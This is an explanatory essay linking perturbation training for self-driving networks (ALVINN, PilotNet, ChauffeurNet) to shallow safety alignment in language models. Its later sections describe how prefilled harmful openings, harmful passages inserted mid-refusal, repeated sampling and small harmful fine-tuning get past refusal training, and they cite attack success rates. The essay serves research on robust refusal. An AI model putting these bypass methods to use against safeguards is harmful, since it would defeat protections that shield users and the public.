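# What self-driving perturbation training suggests about robust refusal in language models

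## Background: how a learned driver and a language model drift from their training data

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of someone who does it well. Engineers have used it since the late 1980s to make cars steer themselves. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also start with imitation learning, since developers first train them to continue text that people have written. A machine trained this way does well in situations like the recorded ones, but its own actions can lead it into unfamiliar situations where the recordings provide little guidance.

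Driving engineers have long dealt with drift by deliberately adding deviations to the training data and labeling each one with a way to recover. ChauffeurNet, a driving network that Waymo described in 2018, is a well-known example. Many language models refuse a harmful request at the start of their response but continue a harmful answer that has already begun. This fault is similar enough to drift in driving that the same method may be worth trying.

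### Copying a driver

A *policy* is a rule that maps the present situation to the next action. A learned driver's policy is a neural network that takes in a view of the road and outputs steering and speed. The simplest way to train it is *behaviour cloning*. Engineers record an expert driving, split the recording into pairs of situation and action, and adjust the network until it gives the recorded action a high probability in each recorded situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the loss to minimise as the average of −log π(a | h, g), where a is the expert's action, h the observations so far, g the task and π the policy. This loss scores each recorded moment separately, and the network never controls the car during this training.

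*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car approaching a yellow light. A human driver who is braking now was almost always braking a moment ago, so a network that can see the previous action learns to rely on it to predict the current one. If the network brakes once by mistake when it is controlling the car, that action becomes part of its next input, and it brakes again. The car ends up stopped at a light that the human driver would have driven through.

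*Covariate shift* is the gap between the situations in a policy's training data and those it encounters when its own actions determine what comes next. Spencer and colleagues trace the first report of it in driving to Dean Pomerleau's 1989 work. Good demonstrators make the gap worse in one respect, because a driver who never drifts towards the kerb provides no examples of how to steer away from it.

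### The same loop in text

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Next-token prediction* trains the model on real text by raising the probability it assigns to each token that comes next.

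Training a language model to predict the next token of human text is behaviour cloning. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) formally treats the model as the policy, the text so far as the situation, and the next token as the action, which produces the next situation when appended to the text. It shows that the language-modelling and behaviour-cloning losses are then equal up to a constant. Language researchers call covariate shift *exposure bias*, because the model predicts each token from human text during training but from its own text in use.

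Arora and colleagues also measured the drift by having GPT-2, a small model even for 2022, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages from 50 tokens to as many as 512. They scored each step against a version of GPT-2 tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The stand-in expert was a weak model, so the exact curve deserves little weight, but later work found the same general trend in much stronger systems.

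Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the simple task of keeping a running sum over many turns, then changed a chosen share of their earlier answers to wrong ones. The more earlier answers were wrong, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. The exception was Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, which stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong.

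Reasoning may not be a general cure. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with three commercial models, one of which had a reasoning budget, and reported performance drops of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Their remedy amounts to perturbation training. When they put synthetic mistakes into the conversations used for reinforcement learning (training by reward), small open models did 43–60% better in the presence of mistakes than after the same training without them. The experiments did not cover harmful requests, where the model has to abandon the answer instead of correcting it.

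### Refusal, and answers that somebody else has started

A language model trained only on next-token prediction will continue a harmful text much as it continues any other. In *refusal training*, a later stage, a developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards refusals over compliant answers, until the model is likely to refuse such requests. Most of these examples show an *entry refusal*, one that starts with the first words of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that ordinary safety training mostly affects those first few tokens.

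The *prefix* is the part of an answer that is already written when the model chooses its next token. Normally the model wrote it, but *prefilling* inserts a prefix that the model did not write. Some services let developers do this for harmless reasons, such as setting the output format, and anyone who runs a downloadable model can do it. The model predicts the next token from the preceding text, whoever wrote it. If the prefix is the opening of a harmful answer, the model faces a situation that does not appear in entry refusals. The *recovery probability* is the chance that the model still ends up refusing when it continues from such a prefix.

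### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

The standard estimate of what early errors can cost comes from Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Take a task of T steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose the learned policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the situations that the expert's own runs produce. Then, in the form in which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restated the theorem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010),

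J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert. The theorem assumes nothing about how the policy behaves in situations the expert never reaches. It might be wrong there every time.

The bound contains T² because ε doesn't measure how the learner behaves outside the expert's situations. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner stays in the expert's situations until its first mistake, so the error rate ε applies up to that point. Over T steps, the chance of a first mistake is therefore at most εT. After that mistake we know nothing more about the policy, so we have to allow the full cost of 1 for each remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying the two gives εT².

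Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, describe this as an inability to get back on track, and note that a run of T steps cannot lose more than T. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound εT² already equals that maximum of 100, so it excludes no possible loss.

Real tasks can come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction, which is closer to text than to driving. A model makes a mistake with probability ε when given the correct previous symbol, but then has to run on its own output. At ε = 1%, its expected number of mistakes in 100 steps is about 29, compared with one if it always received the correct previous symbol.

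### A road with two states

A toy example shows why the ability to recover matters. Suppose a car has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step and, once off, never returns. The chance that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which reaches 63% by step 100. On average, the car spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the road.

If the car instead has a 50% chance per step of getting back, and nothing else changes, its time off the road falls to about 2 steps. To get the same result without any recovery, the engineer would have to cut the chance of leaving the road from 1% to about 0.04% per step, a factor of 25. Even with only a 10% chance of return per step, the car spends just 8 or so steps off the road. On a longer drive of 200 steps, the car spends about 114 steps off the road if it has no way back, and about 4 if it has a 50% chance of return per step.

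Prefilling a model's response with harmful text is like starting a drive with the car already off the road. The chance of leaving the road then hardly matters. A car that cannot return stays off for all 100 steps, while one with a 50% chance of returning at each step spends about 3 steps off the road. A model can therefore reliably refuse at the start of a response and still have no protection against a harmful prefix.

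Ross and colleagues proved a general version of the good case. Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward, and that the policy has an error rate of at most ε *in the situations it produces itself*. The extra cost is then at most uεT, which grows only in proportion to the length T. The bound u stays small when the expert can recover within a few steps. But the expert's ability to recover doesn't help a policy that has never seen a recovery, so Ross and colleagues also proposed DAgger, which asks the expert to label the situations the learner has reached.

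### How seriously to take the bound

The bound describes a worst case, and cloned policies often do much better. Spencer and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning solved several benchmarks that other researchers had used to demonstrate compounding errors. They attribute this to the network's ability to match the expert's policy exactly in those benchmarks, so that enough data drives its error towards zero. Where the network cannot match the expert, some error always remains, and how much it accumulates depends on how well the demonstrations cover the situations the learner visits. If the learner visits no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrations do, the worst-case accumulated error is proportional to C times T rather than to T squared. Injected deviations can be understood as a way to add that coverage, since they put into the data situations that a competent expert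 would hardly ever reach.

Newer theory is even more favorable to cloning, as long as the expert makes no errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, start from a result that cloning with the usual loss needs no more demonstrations for long tasks than for short ones, provided that the network can represent the expert's policy and the total reward stays within a fixed range. They then let the expert make random errors. Once the error rate passes roughly one in T, for a task of T steps, the number of demonstrations that cloning needs grows exponentially with T. If the learner can instead consult the same error-prone expert in situations that the learner's own actions lead to, the number grows only polynomially. For an answer of 500 tokens, the threshold is about 0.2%, which is hard for any training set to meet.

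Roboticists still disagree about whether compounding explains the failures they see. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) found that in simulated manipulation tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with unlimited fresh data, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. Compounding could explain the difference, since fewer decisions mean fewer chances to go wrong. But they also cite a policy that decided at every step, from a delayed observation, and did as well as one that committed to a batch of actions. The bound is therefore a reason to look for drift, but it can't establish that drift caused any particular failure.

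### What corresponds to what

Arora and colleagues' comparison of policies to language models extends to the parts of perturbation training. A *perturbation* is a deliberate deviation added to training data, and a *recovery label* is the action or text that the policy or language model is trained to produce after it.

| | Driving | Refusal in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Car's position on the road | Request and text prefix |
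| Action | Steering and speed | Next token |
| Perturbation | Car moved off the lane centre | Harmful opening placed in the answer |
| Recovery label | Steering correction | Turn to refusal |
| Trial of the whole loop | Simulator run | Sampled answer |

Anyone who wants to train or judge a refusing model along these lines has three questions to settle.

The deviations in the training data can be *on-policy*, meaning situations produced by the model being trained, or *off-policy*, meaning situations taken from elsewhere. They can also start early or late in an answer. The choice matters because training on deviations that never occur in use wastes effort, and an attacker may find the ones left out.

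The right correction is less obvious for a language model than for a car. A car that has drifted should return to its lane, and the geometry largely determines the steering. A model halfway into a harmful answer could stop, explain itself or offer something safe. It will learn to produce whatever the training label contains, perhaps also in situations where nobody wanted that response.

The correction can be tested in an open or a closed loop. An *open-loop test* compares single predictions with a recording and never lets the policy act on its own output. In a *closed-loop test*, each output changes the next situation. *Physical AI* warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in the closed loop. Arora and colleagues likewise found that perplexity, the standard open-loop score for language models, did not capture the build-up of errors in GPT-2's own text.

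## The driving record: what injected deviations fixed and what they did not

Pomerleau's 1989 report of drift came from ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau warned that the network's training must include examples of steering back to the road centre after a mistake. Engineers have since produced such examples by moving cameras, warping images, disturbing a driver's steering and redrawing recorded trajectories. The better-controlled experiments show large gains in staying on the road and much smaller ones in avoiding collisions. At NVIDIA, the perturbations also gave the network a misleading cue to steer by.

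### ALVINN: fifteen examples from one image

The first version of ALVINN learned from 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads from many positions and angles, so its training set included off-centre views from the start. The label for each picture was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. After this training, ALVINN drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

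Generating the pictures of artificial roads took about six hours of computing, and the network drove poorly in situations they didn't cover. For example, if the artificial roads curved less than the test road, it handled sharp bends badly. Pomerleau therefore switched to training on live video while a person drove the van, but this gave the network no examples of recovery.

Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), dealt with this by shifting each video frame sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres. Each frame became fifteen training examples, showing the van up to 1.75 metres from its true position. He adjusted the driver's steering direction in each copy to allow for the shift.

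In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from the same period, Pomerleau also rotated the images. He chose random shifts of up to 1.25 metres and random rotations of up to 6 degrees. He labelled each altered image with the steering that would return the van to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead.

After training on about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive for up to half a mile at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, on roads that included stretches it had never seen. Pomerleau (1993), in *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving*, reported speeds of up to 55 miles per hour. Neither of the two earlier papers on live training compares the network with one trained on unaltered images, so they show that the method worked but not how much the altered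 images contributed.

Pomerleau recorded a failure that the altered images did not fix. On a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in the direction it had trained in, but on the way back, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Shifting and rotating the images could not have prevented this, because the ditch stayed on the right in every copy. He concluded that the training drives had to be more varied.

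### NVIDIA: side cameras, and a cue nobody intended

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) revived the method with a larger network and some real off-centre views. The engineers mounted three cameras behind the windscreen, and the left and right ones recorded the road as seen from a car that has strayed to one side. Software warped the nearest image to simulate positions between the cameras and all rotations. The engineers drew the size of each deviation from a bell curve with twice the spread they had measured in human drivers. The recovery label was the steering that would return the car to the right position and heading in two seconds.

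After training on about 72 hours of recorded driving, the system steered the car for roughly 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the engineers assumed for their simulator, a human took over about once every five minutes. The car also drove ten miles of a divided highway with no takeovers.

These results include no run without the added images, but an earlier trial by the same group came close. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the group first tried the network on a small wheeled robot, using training images with sideways shifts but no effective rotations. The robot followed an off-road path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off it. The engineers suspected that it could correct its position but not its heading. After they added rotated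 images with matching steering corrections, the robot stayed on the path. Training on shifts had not been enough to teach the network to recover from rotations, although the two usually occur together.

The warping caused a more troublesome problem. The software assumed that everything below the horizon was flat ground, so it distorted poles, trees and other cars. In 2016 the engineers judged that this did little harm to training. By mid-2019 their newer networks were scoring increasingly well in a simulator that used the same warping, while the real car became less stable.

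The networks had learned to use the distortion as a cue. At that time, the label for a shifted image was a path back to where the human had driven. Larger shifts distorted poles more and had larger corrections in their labels, so a network could work out the correction from a pole without using the road. The simulator warped its images too, so the distortion always pointed back to the human driver's path, and a network that followed it got a high score. On a real road there was no distortion to follow. The engineers noticed the problem when networks trained only to stay in lane made perfect lane changes in the simulator wherever the human in the recording had changed lanes.

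To measure the effect, they drove the same highway twice, once close to the left edge of the lane and once close to the right, and ran the network in a simulation built from each recording. A network that steers by the road should hold the same position in both. The score is

½ |(y_L − y_avg)/h_L + (y_R − y_avg)/h_R| × 100%

where y_L and y_R are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two simulations, y_avg is their mean, and h_L and h_R are the human's distances. If the human drove a metre to each side and the network half a metre, the score is 50%. Networks tuned for the simulator often scored above that.

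The engineers fixed this by using the hand-marked lane centre as the label instead of the human's path. Human drivers wander around the centre, typically with a standard deviation of 20 cm, so the amount of warping no longer determined the distance to the labelled path. Scores fell below 5%, and the networks drove very well on the road. Although NVIDIA's simulator was a closed-loop test, it still rewarded the wrong behaviour because it made its deviations in the same way as the training data.

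### Noise in the driver's controls

ALVINN and the NVIDIA system both calculated the steering correction. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) recorded it from a human driver instead. They first used three cameras, as NVIDIA had, but found the resulting policies not robust enough. So during part of the data collection, they added a disturbance to the human driver's steering signal. The disturbance built up gradually and then faded, so the car drifted as it would under a slightly faulty policy. DART, a related method, adds independent noise at every step.

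In one recorded example, the disturbance pushes the car to the right for about a second, and the driver then takes a second and a half to bring it back. The car responds to the sum of the driver's steering and the disturbance, but the training data contain only the camera images and the driver's steering. A network trained on the sum would learn to veer off the road as well as to return to it.

Only about 12 minutes of the two hours of simulated driving contained this noise. Codevilla and colleagues trained the network in one simulated town, then tested it on 50 routes there and 50 in a second town not used in training. They ran the same comparison on a one-fifth-scale truck, which followed a route with 14 intersections in a residential area.

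| | Full training | Without steering noise | Without changes to image appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed, training town | 88% | 56% | 80% |
| Trips completed, new town | 64% | 22% | 0% |
| Human interventions per run, model truck | 0.67 | 8.67 | 39 |

This is strong evidence that a small amount of recovery data can greatly improve driving, since nothing else in the system changed. The truck figures are averages of three runs, except for the last, which comes from a single run because Codevilla and colleagues stopped to avoid breaking the truck.

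The last column concerns variation in the camera images, which were given random changes of brightness, contrast and blur and had patches blanked out. In the familiar town, removing the steering noise from training hurt performance far more than removing these image changes. In the new town, removing the image changes hurt more, and the network trained without them completed no trips. Knowing how to steer back to the lane doesn't help much if the network can't recognise the lane in an unfamiliar street.

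### ChauffeurNet

Driving against strong injected noise exhausted Codevilla and colleagues' driver. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network developed at Waymo that needed no driver for its perturbations. Instead of camera images, the network received a top-down drawing of its surroundings. Separate software detected other road users and drew them as boxes, along with the lanes, traffic lights and intended route. From this drawing, the network predicted the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart. The engineers could move the car in a training example just by redrawing the picture, so there were no distorted poles to reveal the change.

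The engineers started from plain behaviour cloning on about 26 million examples, or 60 days of driving. Even in this baseline, they hid the car's past motion in half of the examples as a safeguard, so that the network could not simply continue that motion, as the car at the yellow light does in Spencer and colleagues' example. The cloned network could still get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

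To make a perturbed example, the engineers took a recorded stretch of driving and kept its start and end. They moved the car at the midpoint by up to 0.5 metres along each axis and turned it by up to π/3 radians (60 degrees) either way, ten times ALVINN's range. Then they fitted a smooth path through all three points and used the part after the midpoint as the recovery label. They discarded paths that curved too sharply to be practical, but kept ones that hit other vehicles or left the road. They gave perturbed examples one-tenth the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to drive in a perturbed way.

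A path that runs into a parked car is a bad thing to copy, so Bansal and colleagues added losses that penalise the outcome directly. The collision loss at prediction step k is

L_collision = (1/WH) Σ B_k(x, y) · Obj_k(x, y)

The sum runs over all pixels of an image W pixels wide and H pixels high. B_k is the network's estimated probability that its own car covers a pixel, and Obj_k is 1 where there is another road user and 0 elsewhere. The road loss has the same form but replaces Obj_k with a map that is 1 everywhere off the road. A third loss penalises deviation from the shape of the target path, regardless of speed. Two more losses train the network to predict where other road users will go and which areas are road.

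The perturbations and the new losses depend on each other. Recorded driving contains no collisions, so once a network copies it well, the collision loss has almost nothing left to correct. Perturbed paths that hit something keep it active. The combined loss is

L = w_imit · (imitation losses) + w_env · (environment losses)

where the environment losses are the five just described. One version of the network used a w_imit of 0.5. Another used *imitation dropout*, which sets w_imit to 0 or 1 at random for each example, with equal chances. On about half of the examples, the network then had no instruction to copy anything.

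Bansal and colleagues compared five versions in simulation, each trained with a different set of these ingredients. All five handled simple tasks such as lane following and stopping at red lights. The harder tests had 20 cases each. In one test, the car started off-centre and at an angle as it approached a bend. In another, it had to get past a car parked on the right.

| Version | Recovery from lane departure | Passing the parked car |
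|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | No cases | Collision in about half, sometimes stuck |
| With perturbations | The slower half | Collision in about half |
| With perturbations and environment losses | The slower half | Collision in about half |
| As above, imitation weight halved | All cases | Collision in about half |
| As above, imitation dropout instead | All cases | Collision in 10% |

Perturbations alone took the network from never recovering to recovering whenever it started slowly. Adding the environment losses at full imitation weight did not improve recovery at higher speeds. Recovery at those speeds improved only when Bansal and colleagues reduced the influence of imitation, which they think helped by giving the environment losses more relative weight.

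In the parked-car test, perturbations did not measurably reduce collisions. Halving the imitation weight did not help either, but imitation dropout did, even though both give imitation the same average weight of 0.5. A plausible reason is that dropout leaves some examples where the collision penalty does not compete with a path the network is supposed to copy. In a third test, which placed a slower car ahead, dropout did worse than halving the imitation weight in the two cases with the largest difference in speed. The network with dropout moved to pass the slower car and grazed the left edge of the road.

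The samples are small. Luck can't explain the rise from 0 recoveries to 20 out of 20, but even if the cases had been a random sample, 20 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. They weren't random, since the parked-car cases came from four locations at five starting speeds each. Bansal and colleagues also warn against reading the 10% collision rate as an absolute measure, because in the fastest cases the car may not have had time to steer around the obstacle.

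On 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, an open-loop test ranked two of the networks in the wrong order. The network trained only by cloning predicted positions closer to the expert's than the network trained with imitation dropout, which drove far better. On perturbed examples, though, the cloning-only network had a larger error than the version trained on perturbations. An open-loop test can therefore show that a network can't recover, if the test examples include situations that call for recovery.

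Bansal and colleagues also tested the version with imitation dropout on a real car, where it handled stop signs and turns and drove for long periods without leaving its path. They give no failure rate for these drives, but they report several weaknesses. The network's view extended only 64 metres ahead, which limited merging at T-junctions and turning off fast roads. It could not manage U-turns or cul-de-sacs, sometimes got stuck while edging past an obstacle at low speed, and occasionally planned turns that the car could not make. In rare situations it drove too aggressively. Bansal and colleagues expected to need exploration in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, for these situations and for interactive manoeuvres such as merging.

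### What later planners found

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, tested perturbation on a common benchmark, nuPlan, which draws on 1,300 hours of recorded city driving. The planner steers a simulated car for 15 seconds at a time and receives a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and similar qualities. Cheng and colleagues varied what the planner knew about its own car, then added the parts of perturbation training one at a time. These are the scores with other traffic replayed from the recordings:

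| What the planner knows about its own car | No perturbation | Perturbed | Perturbed and re-centred | Also with a fitted path back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading | 72 | 74 | 86 | 81 |
| Also speed and acceleration | 81 | 80 | 82 | 82 |
| Also steering angle, with motion inputs hidden at random | 77 | 78 | 86 | 83 |

Perturbation alone produced almost no improvement. The gain came from re-centring, or recalculating the scene's coordinates around the car's new position. When a planner is in use, its input always has its own car at the centre. Without re-centring, the training examples place the car somewhere else, so the planner is trained to recover on inputs it will never receive on the road. NVIDIA's slanted poles are a different fault with the same origin, because in both cases the perturbation changed something besides the car's position on the road.

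The last column shows that fitting a smooth path back to the expert's route, as ChauffeurNet did, lowered the score of the two planners that had gained the most from perturbation. Keeping the expert's recorded path as the label worked better. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the artificial paths do not resemble the way experts drive, and that the controller can close a small gap on its own. Their result shows that a geometrically correct recovery label can be worse than a natural one. Fitted paths may not have been a mistake in ChauffeurNet, however, because it trained with collision and road losses, while Cheng and colleagues used pure imitation.

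Perturbation also failed to help planners that relied on a shortcut. A planner that saw the car's recent motion scored 66 without perturbation and 65 with the full treatment. Cheng and colleagues think that such a planner mostly continues its past motion. Planners that were given the car's speed and acceleration had a similar problem. When Cheng and colleagues randomly hid the speed, acceleration and steering inputs during training, the benefit of perturbation reappeared, as the bottom row of the table shows. If perturbation doesn't improve a planner, engineers may first need to remove a shortcut.

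The planners that drove worse again got higher open-loop scores. Planners with access to past motion scored about 90 in the open-loop test but only 57 to 61 when they controlled the car. The planner given only its position and heading scored 81 in the open-loop test and 86 when it controlled the car.

Even a planner that copied the expert perfectly would deviate somewhat, because the benchmark's standard controller does not follow a path exactly. When Cheng and colleagues replayed the expert's own path through that controller, it scored 94, and 86 on a set of harder situations. With perfect tracking, the scores were 97 and 92. A planner therefore needs some ability to recover, however low its own error rate.

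Later planners combined perturbation with other methods. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) describes PLUTO, a 2024 planner that combines changes to the car's own recorded state with contrastive learning, which compares related examples, to reduce both shortcuts and covariate shift. The 2025 paper instead broadens coverage by using the recorded trajectories of other vehicles as additional demonstrations. Because people actually drove these paths, this approach avoids the artificial labels that hurt Cheng and colleagues' planners, but careful drivers rarely demonstrate how to recover from dangerous situations.

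### Why robotaxi safety figures do not settle the matter

A robotaxi fleet's crash rate measures the whole system, so the safety of today's robotaxis doesn't prove that perturbation training works, even though ChauffeurNet came from Waymo, which now runs such a fleet. In the ChauffeurNet experiments, the learned network was only the planner. Other software detected road users from laser and camera data, supplied the map and the route, and turned the planned path into steering and braking. Bansal and colleagues wrote that their network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning, so a good safety record at the same company years later can't be evidence for that network.

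Even within NVIDIA's project, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. An early version of its system drove about 10 km on a highway between human takeovers, and by 2020 the best version averaged about 500 km. Both trained on shifted and rotated images, so simply using perturbations cannot explain the fifty-fold improvement. Bojarski and colleagues describe many other changes in those years, including far more data, cleaner labels, a better controller and the switch to lane-centre paths. In simulation, changing the image resolution alone increased the distance between failures by about 50%.

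An operator could credit perturbation training with a fleet's safety only by comparing otherwise identical cars trained with and without it. Codevilla and colleagues made this comparison with a model truck, and Bansal and colleagues made it in simulation, with 20 cases per test. In both studies, the vehicles trained with perturbations kept to the road much better. In Bansal and colleagues' parked-car test, however, they were no better at avoiding collisions until the engineers also changed the training losses.

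## Why a refusal can give way once a harmful answer has begun

Refusal examples, like recordings of a careful driver, rarely show a recovery from a mistake. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, calls the resulting fault *shallow safety alignment*, because the training changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer.

### What safety training changed

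Qi and colleagues compared small open models before and after safety training. The *base model* has learned only to predict the next token, while the *aligned model* has also learned to refuse. They tested the models on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Meta's aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. An aligned version of Google's Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 97% of the time.

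To see how much these openings mattered, they prefilled the base models' answers with them. The table gives the share of answers that were harmful.

| Base model | No opening | "I apologize" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69% | 14% | 2% |
| Gemma-7B | 85% | 14% | 1% |

With the longer opening, the base models looked about as safe as the aligned ones. People who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to do what they just refused, so the base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusal opening likely and relying on what the base model has already learned for the rest of the answer.

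Qi and colleagues then checked whether the aligned models had taken the shortcut. They collected harmful answers to the same requests from a version of GPT-3.5 without working safeguards. At each position in these answers, they compared the next-token probabilities of the base and aligned models using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so well into a harmful answer, the aligned models' predictions were similar to those of their base models.

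As a result, prefilling the aligned models with longer and longer stretches of the harmful answers quickly raised the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked requests that end in a harmful answer, from near zero to over 50%.

Shallow training was also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Its predictions changed most at the first few tokens, where the safety training had been concentrated.

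### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A simple calculation shows how a model can pass a safety test without any ability to recover. Suppose for now that an answer that opens with a refusal always stays a refusal. Then

P(harmful answer) = a × (1 − r)

where a is the chance that the answer opens harmfully and r is the recovery probability. An ordinary test measures only the product.

Two models could both open harmfully once in a thousand requests, with one never recovering and the other recovering 90% of the time. On a test of 330 requests, the first has a 72% chance of giving no harmful answers and the second has a 97% chance, so both would usually get a perfect score. Prefilling a harmful opening sets a, the probability of opening harmfully, to 1. The first model then fails every time, while the second fails 10% of the time.

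The same product explains why training by reward does little to improve recovery. For the model that never recovers, lowering a from 0.1% to 0.05% would halve its harmful answers. Raising r, the probability of recovery, from 0 to 50% would have the same effect, but the model could learn this only from the one sampled answer in a thousand that opens harmfully. As Qi and colleagues point out, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful prefix, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. Supervised examples don't teach recovery either, because people don't naturally write answers that begin to help and then refuse.

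Besides prefilling, attackers can raise a by searching for text that makes a compliant opening more likely when added to the request. They can also sample many answers, often with settings that make unlikely tokens more common. Even if a stays at 0.1%, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one harmful opening.

### Predictable tokens teach little

Refusal examples are often hundreds of tokens long, and training uses every token. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the later tokens nevertheless have so little effect because the base model can already predict them.

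Training changes a network's weights according to the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of each change. With the usual next-token loss, −log p, the push on the correct token's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is therefore 0.95 when p is 5% and 0.01 when p is 99%. A base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, so the opening produces a large push. The rest of the refusal is fairly predictable once the opening is in place, so it produces a smaller one. As a result, the update mostly affects the opening. Later tokens remain predictable afterwards, so the next update follows the same pattern.

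Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue an answer in the way it began *autoregressive consistency*. Their formal definition is strict. For every answer in the training data and every ε above zero, however small, there must be a position after which the base model always gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. They then show that at those late positions

size of the gradient of the model's probabilities < C√(2ε)

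where C limits how strongly the weights can affect the model's raw scores. The factor comes from the step that turns scores into probabilities. The matrix describing that step has a squared size of at most 1 − p², which is less than 2ε when p is above 1 − ε.

Their main theorem extends this from one update to a whole training run. It covers supervised training on refusals and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer. The theorem assumes that the gradients and their rates of change stay bounded, and that the learning rate is low enough to keep the total change to the weights small. Under these conditions, the model's late predictions end up close to those of the base model. A long training run or a high learning rate could violate these conditions.

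The data support a much weaker version of the main assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to successive tokens of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off around 0.5 instead of approaching 1. At ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees that late gradients are small. If the average probability is 0.5, the average push on the correct token is also 0.5. The push on an early token cannot exceed 1, so on this measure a late token has, on average, at least half the effect of an early one. A typical refusal also has many more late tokens than early ones.

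Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where several wordings may be equally good. This defence is reasonable, because much of the remaining push may go into choosing between "request" and "question", and very little into choosing between refusing and complying. But they did not measure the two separately. The theory gives a plausible reason for shallow training, but the measurements are too far from its assumptions to show that this reason explains most of it.

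If the theory is right that models tend to continue whatever they have most recently begun, harmful text should be able to divert a refusal that is already well under way. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting short harmful passages at random points in refusals. Llama-2-7B-Chat and the newer Gemma-2-9b-it then produced harmful answers more than 75% of the time. Even a ten-token passage could redirect them, and a long refusal before the passage offered little protection. Lyu and colleagues also found that training a model to recover near the start of an answer only partly helped it recover at later positions.

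### The case for incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to weak gradients late in the answer, but they think a token's late position itself weakens its gradient. They argue that the longer context a late token depends on dilutes its gradient. An early token affects every later prediction, so the weights behind it receive gradients from many parts of the loss.

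This explanation is less convincing than the one based on predictability. During training, the model predicts every token from the text it is given, and each prediction passes through the same number of network layers wherever it falls in the answer, so the gradient doesn't have to be weaker at later positions. Bach and colleagues define a way to measure gradient size at each position but report no values for it in their main text.

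*Base-favoured tokens*, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does, offer a way to look for places where training has not gone far enough. Harmful contexts had about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting marks and common words.

These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to 1, so whenever two models differ, the base model must favour some tokens. A harmful word that safety training made less likely would also count as base-favoured. The comparison also used the base version of Llama 3.1 and the aligned version of the earlier Llama 3, so some differences may not come from safety training.

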